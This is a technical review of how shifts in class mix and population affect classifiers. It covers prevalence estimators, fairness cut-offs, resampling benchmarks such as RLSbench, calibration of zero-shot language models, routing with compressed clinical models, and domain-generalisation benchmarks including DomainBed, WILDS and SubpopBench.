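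All of these methods require data on each person's group at deployment. Many organisations don't collect this data or prefer not to use it, and collecting it raises privacy concerns. But leaving it out can also do harm. In a lending example, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar found that creditworthy applicants in every group were more likely to get a loan under their method, which uses group data, than when the sensitive features were omitted. The lender's profit was also higher.

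Noise in the prevalence estimates also makes separate cut-offs noisy. In a group of 100 patients, the cut-off could move substantially from one month to the next even if nothing about the patients had changed.

US law limits both the use of separate cut-offs and the differences in selection rates that a common cut-off can produce. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a flag in the running example meant a job offer, the groups' rates of 26% and 18% would fail this test despite their identical error rates, because 18/26 is 69%.

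Finally, a group's recorded prevalence may be wrong. COMPAS data record arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. Suppose true prevalence is 20% in both of the clinic's groups, but doctors never diagnose half the ill patients in the second group. The test flags 260 of every 1,000 patients there, of whom 180 are ill but only 90 have a diagnosis on record. A score calibrated to the records would give flagged patients in that group a 35% probability of illness when the true probability is 69%, and it would pass every calibration check that uses the same records.

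## Experiments that change the class mix on purpose

A clinic rarely learns the true prevalence of a disease among its patients, so it can't easily check whether a correction worked. Researchers avoid this problem by creating the shift themselves. They take labelled cases, draw a sample with a class mix they choose, and hide the labels from the method they are testing. They can then compare the estimated mix with the true one, and the corrected predictions with the hidden labels.

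### Ways of imposing a shift

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled X-rays, half of them from ill patients. To imitate a clinic with 20% prevalence, an experimenter draws 200 images at random from the ill patients and 800 from the healthy ones.

Experimenters can choose the new mix in several ways. A knock-out shift removes part of one class. If ten digits are equally common, removing half of the fives lowers their share from 10% to 5.3%. A tweak-one shift sets the share of one class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. If sevens make up 70% of cases, each of the other nine digits makes up 3.3%.

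A Dirichlet shift draws the entire class mix at random, and smaller values of the parameter α produce more extreme mixes. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) centre the draws on the training mix. With three equally common classes, their formula gives each class an average share of 33%, with a standard deviation of 8 points at α = 10, 24 points at α = 1 and 41 points at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, one class usually makes up nearly the whole sample. Values of α from different studies are not directly comparable, because some formulas multiply α by the number of classes and others don't.

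Sampling at random within each class keeps p(x|y) the same, so label shift holds by construction if the training and test cases come from the same population. Even hidden subclasses, such as mild and severe cases, keep their proportions, whereas a real outbreak might change them. For this reason, Iqbal and colleagues call their own results an optimistic case for correction.

The size of the pool limits how severe a shift the experiment can usefully simulate. If the hospital had only 20 X-rays from ill patients, a simulated clinic of 1,000 patients at 80% prevalence would repeat each one about 40 times, so one unusual scan could noticeably change the result.

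Removing positives from the training set changes the class mix but also gives the classifier fewer positives to learn from, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by resampling only the deployment cases.

The error measure affects which method performs best. Suppose an estimate of the share of ill patients is 3 points too high. If half of the training cases were ill, the importance weight for illness is wrong by 0.06. If only 1% were ill, the weight is wrong by 3, and its squared error is 2,500 times as large. Squared error in the weights therefore mostly reflects classes that were rare in training. The sum of the absolute errors in the class shares counts a 3-point error equally in every class.

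### Comparing the estimators

Early comparisons relied heavily on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). In 2020, Alexandari and colleagues found that the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLLS) with bias-corrected calibration consistently outperformed the confusion-matrix estimator (BBSE) and its regularised version, RLLS.

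That combination is still the usual standard of comparison. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, a method meant to depend less on calibration. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the cases on which the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, corrects each one for the class mix counted so far, and adds its most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects every case for the resulting mix and counts again. Because LEIP counts only the most probable class for each case, the probabilities can be somewhat wrong.

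Zhang and colleagues report that LEIP was more accurate than maximum likelihood on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with several calibration methods and sizes of shift. But they assume an accurate classifier, so their result may not extend to difficult tasks. Counting predicted classes works when errors are rare, as they are for handwritten digits. In the running example, the test flags 26% of patients at a clinic where 20% are ill. LEIP would count every flagged patient as ill and return 26%, whereas both older estimators return 20%.

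The method in Alsulaimawi's *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also relies on confident predictions. It is for two-class problems in which prevalence keeps changing. It updates its estimate of prevalence as cases arrive and moves the decision threshold without retraining the network. Alsulaimawi reports that it had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, than competing methods under large simulated shifts. Alsulaimawi also proves that, if prevalence changes smoothly, the extra loss from not knowing the true prevalence grows no faster than √(T log T) over T cases, so the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

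However, confident cases can be unrepresentative. Suppose the classifier is confident and correct about 90% of healthy patients but only 60% of ill ones, and gives everyone else an uncertain score. At 20% prevalence, only 14% of the confident cases would be ill. A method that estimates prevalence from confident cases has to correct for this difference or keep it small.

These newer results show that other methods can outperform calibrated maximum likelihood on easy images, but they don't yet overturn the older ranking. Calibrated maximum likelihood is also supported by a proof that it converges to the true class mix when its assumptions hold.

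### Adding a presentation shift

Resampling can also test what happens when the cases within a class look different. In *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues assembled 14 datasets, including photographs, satellite images, tissue slides, online comments, census records and hospital readmissions. Each dataset has several versions, for example from different hospitals, regions or years, which already differ by some presentation shift. The class mix hardly varies between versions, so the experimenters had to change it by resampling.

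They formed 56 pairs of a training population and a deployment population. They varied only the deployment mix, because developers can often choose their training data but have little control over deployment. For each pair, they used the original deployment mix and four Dirichlet settings, with two random draws for each of the five, which gave 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 adaptation methods with ordinary training on the labelled data.

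Five of the methods align the features of the two populations. Earlier theory had shown that alignment can force errors when the class mixes differ. The benchmark tested whether other kinds of adaptation avoid these errors.

When the class mix changed little or not at all, adaptation often improved on ordinary training. Under the most severe change, the adaptation methods other than Noisy Student, a form of self-training, did worse than ordinary training. Methods designed for class mix and appearance changing together also often did worse, so the weakness was not limited to alignment methods.

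In self-training, a classifier labels the deployment cases and then trains on those labels, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. For images, some methods also train the network to give the same answer for distorted copies of a picture. A change in class mix makes the pseudo-labels less reliable. With the 90% test, 10% of flagged patients are healthy when prevalence is 50%, but half are healthy when it is 10%. If a model trains on these flags at 10% prevalence, half of its examples of illness are healthy patients.

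Test-time adaptation adjusts a small part of a trained model to the deployment data. One common method, BN-adapt, recalculates the averages and variances that a network uses to standardise its internal features. This can remove the effect of a new scanner that makes every image brighter. But a change in class mix also moves the averages, and BN-adapt removes that change too, even though it reflects a real difference in prevalence. If a feature averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, its overall average is 0 at 50% prevalence and −0.6 at 20%. Subtracting the new average moves healthy patients from −1 to −0.4, closer to the old cut-off at 0, which causes more false alarms.

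### Balancing the data and reweighting the outputs

Garg and colleagues tested a remedy that works with almost any adaptation method. It has two steps:

1. During training, sample the labelled data so that every class is equally common. Sample the deployment data so that every predicted class is equally common, and repeat this in each round of training as the predictions change.
2. After training, estimate the deployment mix and multiply each class probability by its estimated share, then rescale the results to add up to one.

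The second step applies the correction for a known class mix to a model trained on equal classes. To estimate the class mix, the researchers tried RLLS, MLLS and a simple average of the classifier's probabilities.

Balancing a sample by predicted class balances the true classes only approximately. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the 90% test flags 90 ill and 90 healthy patients, and leaves 10 ill and 810 healthy patients unflagged. A sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients is therefore about 26% ill. That is closer than the original 10% to the 50% in the balanced training data, but still well below it.

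Under large changes in class mix, balancing and reweighting together often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the mix didn't change, they altered accuracy by less than half a point. Balancing typically helped every adaptation method under larger shifts and made no significant difference under small ones. Reweighting helped less consistently, and when the shift was small it slightly reduced accuracy for BN-adapt, Noisy Student and another test-time method, TENT.

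The best method depended on the type of data. FixMatch, a self-training method, did best overall on images when combined with both steps. CDANN, an alignment method, did best on tabular data, also with both steps. On text, ordinary training followed by reweighting did best, so adaptation brought no further improvement.

The remedy relies on estimators designed for pure label shift, so they are not guaranteed to find the right class mix in this benchmark. For images and tabular data, estimates from adapted classifiers were still better than estimates from ordinarily trained ones, which suggests that adaptation can reduce the presentation shift enough to help the estimator. The estimates still fell short of the best possible correction, and the estimators' success depended on how the cases within each class differed.

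The benchmark also showed that the method for deciding when to stop training can distort evaluations of adaptation. Garg and colleagues normally chose the stopping point using held-out cases from the training population, since a real user would have no deployment labels. Using deployment labels instead changed accuracy by about 2 points for images and 8 for tabular data. A study that chooses its stopping point with deployment labels can therefore report gains as large as those from the remedy, but users without such labels could not obtain these extra gains.

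Under a severe shift, reweighting can also raise accuracy while the classifier misses more members of the rarer classes. A hospital would need to see the error rates for each class before deciding whether a 10-point gain in accuracy was worthwhile.

### Language models as classifiers

Zero-shot classifiers are language models that classify text without training on the particular task, so they have no known training mix to put into the correction formula. Iqbal and colleagues tested whether a change in class mix affects zero-shot classifiers differently from ones trained on the task.

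The researchers studied three typed decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. Jev is a commercial model released in September 2026, while Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B are open models built on the Qwen3.5 family. For comparison, the researchers also trained a smaller language model (DeBERTa-v3-large) and a simple classifier based on word frequencies on the full training data for each task.

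The tasks were to identify requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150 and HWU64), sentiment in financial news (FPB), hate speech (HateXplain) and types of question (TREC-6). Each model classified the test cases once, and the researchers resampled the saved probabilities. They specified 35 statistical tests in advance, including tests on 50 class mixes drawn at α = 1.

The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by the probability given to the most likely class, then averages the gap between that probability and accuracy. The table gives results in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

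| Task | Classes | Jev's error, no shift | DeBERTa's error, no shift | Extra increase for Jev under shift | Effect of label-free correction on Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.7 | 1.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 3.6 | 3.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| FPB | 3 | 9.5 | 11.1 | +1.7* | −2.7* |
| HateXplain | 3 | 27.9 | 14.1 | −0.8 | −1.8* |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 4.2 | 2.1 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

Moderate shifts in the class mix generally mattered less than the errors the models already made. On HateXplain, Jev was at least 90% confident in its answers to 45.5% of the original test cases, but only 67.4% of those answers were correct.

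The significant difference between Jev and DeBERTa on FPB is weak evidence that Jev is more fragile. When the researchers averaged over 2,000 mixes instead of 50, the difference shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Its standard deviation for a single mix was 5.4 points, so an average over 50 mixes has a standard error of about 0.8. The researchers had also used FPB test data in early checks. Finally, Jev doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same input, and its calibration error on samples of 500 cases varied by up to 1.2 points between runs.

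Resampling also raised calibration error by between 0.05 and 1.4 points even when the class mix stayed the same. For Jev on FPB, it added 1.1 points, while the average shift at α = 1 added only 0.2. Comparing the shifted sample with the original test set would have made most of this artefact look like an effect of the shift. Iqbal and colleagues avoided this error by comparing the shifted sample with a resampled set that kept the original mix.

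A small average increase in error can hide much larger increases under particular class mixes. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted about 80% of cases before the shift, as a business might do when deciding which cases to send to a person. At α = 1, Jev's average error rate among accepted FPB cases rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%. But on HateXplain, individual mixes raised its error rate among accepted cases by up to 22 percentage points. A company deploys its classifier on one mix at a time, so its error rate could rise far more than the average suggests.

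At α = 0.1, Jev's calibration error increased more than DeBERTa's on all five tasks. On HateXplain, for example, it rose by 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for DeBERTa. The word-frequency classifier deteriorated more than Jev on two tasks, so the gap between Jev and DeBERTa was not a general difference between zero-shot and trained classifiers.

### Correcting a model with no training mix

To correct the zero-shot models, Iqbal and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over a separate set of unlabelled cases and used this average, which they called the implicit prior, in place of a training mix. They then applied the usual EM procedure for maximum likelihood.

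An implicit prior can be far from the true class mix. On FPB, Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of 41.0%, although 59.5% of the cases were neutral. Correcting with the implicit prior reduced Jev's calibration error under shift from 10.7 points to 8.9, but correcting with the true mix increased it to 17.2.

If EM starts from 59.5%, it treats the model's bias as a fall in the number of neutral cases. Alexandari and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting labels for the same reason.

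The correction does not remove the bias. On HateXplain, it reduced Jev's calibration error under shift only from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM reduced it to 7.1, but its calibration step requires labelled cases. On the two tasks where most models were poorly calibrated, the method with labelled cases gave the lowest error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The older advice to calibrate before using maximum likelihood therefore also holds for these newer models, although this comparison was not one of the tests fixed in advance.

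Temperature scaling alone was less dependable. In 31 of 35 combinations, its calibration error rose more under shift than that of the raw probabilities. EM also cannot raise a probability of zero, and Jev assigned zero to the correct answer in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the task.

These experiments always included the correct answer among the options. For CLINC150 and HWU64, the models chose among 18 to 22 types of request from the right group instead of all 150 or 64. When the researchers added a classifier to choose the group, it picked the wrong one 6% to 7% of the time. In those cases, the language models gave their answers an average probability of 70% to 84%, although none of the options was correct.

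### Guarantees that average over classes

A change in class mix can also break a guarantee about error rates. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) studied when a hospital could replace a large language model with a compressed copy that needs less memory. The models had to accept or reject statements extracted from patient records, such as a proposed answer to a question about a case.

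The researchers tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 2,500 decisions from the records of 2,484 patients. Each compressed model handled a case itself if the gap between its scores for accepting and rejecting exceeded a threshold. Otherwise, the case went to the full model. The aim was for the two models to disagree on no more than 5% of the cases the compressed model handled.

One version of the method used a single threshold for all cases, calibrated on 1,250 decisions. Another used separate thresholds for cases the compressed model would accept and cases it would reject. The researchers kept the thresholds fixed and lowered the share of rejections from 50% to 5%. The table shows the disagreement rates for the 4-bit versions, the most heavily compressed.

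| Share of rejections | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, OpenBioLLM-70B | 9.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Single threshold, Llama-3-70B | 3.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate thresholds, worst of eleven models | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

With a single threshold, OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama-3-70B exceeded the 5% target at some class mixes, while the other nine models stayed below it. OpenBioLLM-70B accepted about 93% of cases in the original data, so its threshold mainly reflected acceptances. Its compressed and full versions disagreed on 17.4% of its rejections, so the average disagreement was acceptable only while rejections were rare. Llama-3-70B had the opposite problem, with more disagreement among acceptances.

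Separate thresholds kept every model's rate below 5%, but for three of the eleven this meant sending every rejection to the full model. Even if the two versions never disagree, the method needs 135 calibration cases in a class to guarantee a rate below 5%. Two of the three models had too few rejections to meet that requirement. OpenBioLLM-70B had 91 and BioMistral-7B had four. Across all eleven models, separate thresholds changed the estimated running cost by −0.8 to +7.9 percentage points of the full model's cost, with a median increase of 2.3 points.

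The classes in this experiment are the compressed model's own decisions, so the experiment varies the share of each decision rather than the share of statements that are actually correct. A change in prevalence also alters which cases fall in each predicted class. Suppose the compressed and full versions of a diagnostic model disagree about 2% of the ill patients flagged by the compressed version and 20% of the healthy ones. If the compressed version has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the disagreement rate among flagged patients is 3.8% at 50% prevalence and 11% at 10%. Separate thresholds for each decision would not necessarily prevent this increase. Lazem and Teahan acknowledge that their method requires the cases within each decision class to stay the same.

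The guarantee also does not cover clinical errors. If both versions of a model make the same mistake, the case counts as a success because they agree.

### From an imposed shift to a real one

When an experimenter changes only the class mix, a systematic change in performance must come from the mix or from the sampling procedure. Such experiments are good for finding weaknesses, such as the failures of self-training in RLSbench. They are less useful for predicting how well a correction will work in a hospital, because the way the experimenter samples the cases can determine which method performs best.

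Suppose an experimenter samples patients by test result instead of by illness, so that 26% are flagged. Random sampling within each test result keeps the rates of illness among flagged and unflagged patients the same as in the training population, so the new prevalence is 30.8%. The uncorrected average of the classifier's probabilities matches this figure, while BBSE and MLLS both wrongly give 20%. Sampling by test result guarantees covariate shift, just as sampling by class guarantees label shift.

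RLSbench is a more demanding test because the cases within each class also change between training and deployment. But Garg and colleagues chose the class mix independently of those changes, whereas in a real epidemic the two can change together, as they did with COVID-19. They also chose the mixes at random, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a real clinic would experience a severe change. They hope to extend the benchmark to healthcare and self-driving data in which class mix and appearance change together across places and over time.

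## Benchmark tests of training methods for unseen distributions

RLSbench tested methods that adapt a classifier to unlabelled deployment cases. A company that sells an X-ray model to hundreds of clinics has no such cases when it trains the model, so it must try to build a classifier that works on populations missing from the training data. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation when the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals.

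Most of the proposed methods change the training objective, and most need extra information about groups or environments. Benchmarks compare the methods by training models on some populations and testing them on others.

### What each method minimises

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Suppose that a training set has 1,000 X-rays in four groups:

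| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 375 | 125 |
| No collapsed lung | 125 | 375 |

A model that only detects drains classifies 75% of these images correctly but misclassifies every image in the two smaller groups. One of those groups contains the untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most. The drain is a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

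Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so the two larger groups dominate. Reweighting multiplies the error on each image by a weight, and resampling draws images from small groups more often. If images from the smaller groups count three times as much as the others, all four groups have equal influence and a drain no longer predicts the class. Weighting by class alone would achieve nothing because the classes are already equally common. To use either method on these groups, the developer has to know which images show a drain.

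Logit adjustment needs only the class shares in the training data. A network calculates a raw score f(y) for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. During training, logit adjustment makes the probability of class y proportional to

p(y) × exp(f(y))

and in deployment the developer drops the factor p(y). The class mix is then in that factor instead of in the learned scores. The adjustment can also follow ordinary training, by subtracting log p(y) from each raw score, which is the correction for a known class mix with equal classes as the target. If 10% of training cases are positive, an image with an original probability of 10% gets 50% after adjustment, because its features favour neither class.

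Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error on the worst group:

minimise over f: max over groups g of error(f, g)

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) repeatedly increases the weight of the groups with the largest errors during training. The average error in any mixture of the groups is at most the error in the worst one. For example, if four groups have error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, no change in their shares can raise the overall error above 30%. This guarantee holds only if the cases within each group look the same in deployment as in training. The developer must also know the group of every training case.

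Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a model to find internal features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. If a drain indicates a 90% chance of a collapsed lung in one hospital and 80% in another, the optimal classifier would use the drain differently in each, so IRM should avoid it. If the outline of the lung indicates the same chance in both, IRM can use it. The developer must know which environment each case came from but doesn't have to identify the shortcut.

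In deep feature reweighting (DFR), proposed by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, the developer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common. The assumption is that the network has already learned useful features of the disease and merely gives the shortcut too much weight.

| Method | What the developer must know |
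|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Class of each training case |
| Reweighting, resampling | Class of each training case, and its group if balancing groups |
| Logit adjustment | Class shares in the training data |
| Group DRO | Group of each training case |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environment of each training case |
| DFR | Group of each case in a small held-out set |

### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

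Importance weights had less effect than expected on the deep networks that Byrd and Lipton studied. Once a network fits every training image, each error is close to zero, so multiplying it by even a large weight makes little difference.

An example with two training cases shows how this happens. The positive case is at x = 1 and has a weight of 99, and the negative case is at x = −1 and has a weight of 1. The model's score is ax + b, so its boundary is at −b/a. When a = 5, the boundary that minimizes the logistic loss is at about −0.47, well towards the negative case. When a = 50, it is at about −0.05. Because the boundary separates the cases, increasing a always reduces the loss, so training keeps increasing it. The boundary ends up almost at zero, where it would have been without weights.

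Stopping training early or penalising large parameters preserves some of the weights' effect. Group DRO also loses its effect once the training error is near zero in every group, because no group then stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced group DRO for neural networks, therefore stressed that it needs strong regularisation, meaning penalties or limits that keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

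Adjusting the scores afterwards can also have too little effect when the scores are extreme. In the example, adding log 99, or about 4.6, to the score moves the line to −0.92 when a = 5 but only to −0.09 when a = 50, so extreme scores need to be calibrated first. DFR largely avoids the problem because it fits few parameters, on images that the network hasn't already memorised.

### DomainBed and well-tuned ordinary training

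By 2020, researchers had published many domain generalisation methods but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under the same conditions. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in Terra Incognita they are the locations of wildlife cameras.

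The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

No method improved on the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Ordinary training also outperformed the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed these higher scores to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They noted that these techniques might also improve other methods.

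They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The first tests each setting on held-out cases from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and tests on it. The third, called the oracle, uses labels from the hidden environment, which a real user wouldn't have. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments. CORAL is an alignment method that matches the averages and covariances of features across environments.

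| | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets, held-out training cases | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| All datasets, one environment left out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| All datasets, oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| Colored MNIST, held-out training cases | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Colored MNIST, oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% | 57.6% |

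IRM should work best on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits in two classes, small (0–4) and large (5–9). Colour matches the class in 90% of images in the first environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. The digit's shape predicts the class only 75% of the time, because the dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels. Colour is therefore a better guide than shape in the first two environments but worse than guessing in the third.

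Group DRO can't solve this problem if its groups are the first two environments, because colour is right 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture of them, and the third environment is not such a mixture. IRM could in principle reject colour, because its reliability varies between environments, and keep shape. However, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists accuracies of about 21% in the reversed environment for ordinary training, IRM and group DRO.

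The oracle results suggest that choosing the settings was a large part of the difficulty. With the oracle, IRM was nearly 12 points more accurate than ordinary training. A developer without labels from the third environment will tend to discard a model that uses shape, because it is less accurate on held-out training cases than one that uses colour.

More varied training data can help more than a new objective. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments that added a third training environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the reversed environment remained far below accuracy elsewhere when colour also matched the class in the added environment. The gap became much smaller when the added environment had mostly reversed colours.

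### WILDS and results since 2025

Some of DomainBed's shifts are artificial, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves questioned whether anyone would train on photographs in order to classify cartoons. In 2021, Koh and colleagues released *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Each dataset has its own kind of environment:

| Task | What differs between environments |
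|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Hospital |
| Identifying animals in photographs (iWildCam) | Camera location |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Demographic group mentioned |
| Classifying land use from satellite images (FMoW) | Region and year |
| Classifying the sentiment of product reviews (Amazon) | Reviewer |

The other five datasets cover household wealth, molecules, computer code, heads of wheat and genetic experiments on cells. Some tasks test a model on environments absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. CivilComments tests for subpopulation shift, in which the groups all appear in training but their shares change. Other datasets combine both kinds of shift.

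*WILDS* and DomainBed are still the field's main reference points. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. DomainBed has since grown to 14 methods. The same paper says that large performance gaps remain on the shifts in *WILDS*, even for methods that do well on synthetic tasks. Researchers still test new methods on the same datasets. For example, *DSP-Reg* (2026) compares its method with group DRO, IRM and CORAL on several DomainBed datasets.

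Recent results are similar when the classes also differ in frequency. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares ordinary training with six established methods on four environments. Ordinary training averaged 78.6% accuracy, and the best of the six, which trains on blends of pairs of images, averaged 80.2%. Every method, including the best, was 20 to 23 points less accurate on classes with few training examples than on classes with many.

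*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that use the internal features of language models to detect malicious prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on entirely new datasets than on the standard test. The researchers tried seven remedies, including domain-adversarial training, three forms of reweighting and class balancing. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. One remedy, removing the directions in the features that identified the source dataset, lowered accuracy, apparently because those directions also helped to identify malicious prompts. The researchers acknowledge that their tuning wasn't exhaustive.

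### Large pretrained models

DomainBed's networks were pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address this pretraining. If the pretraining collection included sketches, then sketches are not an unseen kind of image, even if the experimenter withheld all the benchmark's sketches from training.

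The difficulty has grown with models such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions from the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated for CLIP, and that CLIP is highly accurate on them without any training on the task. It concludes that the benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data included similar images. A high score could therefore reflect familiarity with the test conditions rather than an ability to generalise to new ones.

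Larger pretraining sets seem to help the groups where models do worst. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy as they moved from a standard set of images to two progressively larger ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better general features and how much from earlier exposure to the rare groups, but a user benefits either way. Neither stops training from rewarding shortcuts, since a pretrained model's features can also encode a cue such as a chest drain.

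### Benchmarks that cannot detect shortcuts

On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate on the training population are also the most accurate on the new one. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Some have taken it as evidence that shortcuts are rarely a problem in practice, because relying on them should make a model more accurate on the training population but less accurate on the new one.

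Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern instead reveals a flaw in the benchmarks. Suppose drains predict the class correctly 75% of the time at the training hospital and 74% at the test hospital. A model that uses them will do well at both, so the benchmark can't show that it would fail at a third hospital where the association reverses. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen states that a test is useful only if the shortcut's association with the class reverses, or becomes sufficiently weak, in the new environment.

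Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and *WILDS* and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises their recommendations, which are to prefer datasets without this pattern, avoid averaging results across datasets, and choose models by criteria that match the intended use.

If the argument is right, DomainBed's ties between these methods and ordinary training are little evidence either way about whether IRM or group DRO would help against a harmful shortcut. On Colored MNIST, where the association between colour and label reverses in the test environment, IRM still failed unless the experimenters used labels from that environment to choose its settings.

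In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful shifts inside existing benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. They then searched for subsets of images on which models that were more accurate on the training population were less accurate.

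On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The share of images with no disease finding was nearly the same, 38% in the full set and 39% in the subset, but one category of lung-lining disease was more common in the subset. Comparing only the class mix can therefore miss a change in subclasses that affects the model. Subset sizes varied widely between datasets. The subset was about half of the test set for toxic comments and only 6% for PACS.

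Searching for such subsets makes it easier to find one by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models they hadn't used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most difficult images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The search doesn't show how often a real clinic would receive such a selection of patients.

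Abbasnejad and co-authors (2022) had already found a negative correlation on the Camelyon17 tissue slides by comparing models from different random starts and stages of training. They suggested that earlier studies had missed such cases because of biased model selection. When the correlation is negative, the model with the best accuracy on held-out training cases tends to perform poorly on the new population.

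### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, SubpopBench, specifically for changes in the shares of groups. They describe an image as a combination of core features, such as the outline of a lung, and attributes, such as a drain or the type of scanner. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

p(y | core, a) = [p(core | y) / p(core)] × [p(a | y, core) / p(a | core)] × p(y)

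The first factor contains the evidence from the disease itself, which they assume stays the same. The second contains the evidence from the attributes, and the third is the class mix. They distinguish four basic kinds of shift.

In a **spurious correlation**, an attribute is associated with a class in training but not in deployment. In the drain example, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and 50% of all patients do. If we ignore the core features, the second factor is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5, which raises the probability of a collapsed lung from 50% to 75%. Where drains are equally common in both classes, the factor should be 1.

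**Attribute imbalance** means that one value of an attribute is much rarer than another in every class of the training data. If 95% of ill patients and 95% of healthy patients were X-rayed on the same scanner, knowing the scanner doesn't help predict who is ill, but the model is trained on few images from the other scanner.

**Class imbalance.** Some classes are much rarer than others in training, but the tests weight all classes equally. Under the definitions used here, this setting combines class imbalance with label shift, because Yang and colleagues assume equal class shares in deployment.

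**Attribute generalisation.** Some attribute values never occur in training, such as a scanner that a hospital buys later.

Real datasets often combine several of these. Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, has the first three. Its largest group, defined by class and background, makes up 73% of the training images, and its smallest has 56, or 1.2%.

### What rebalancing can and cannot do

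SubpopBench compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets: six of images, two of general text, three of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each algorithm, then reran the best one from three random starts. They trained more than 10,000 models.

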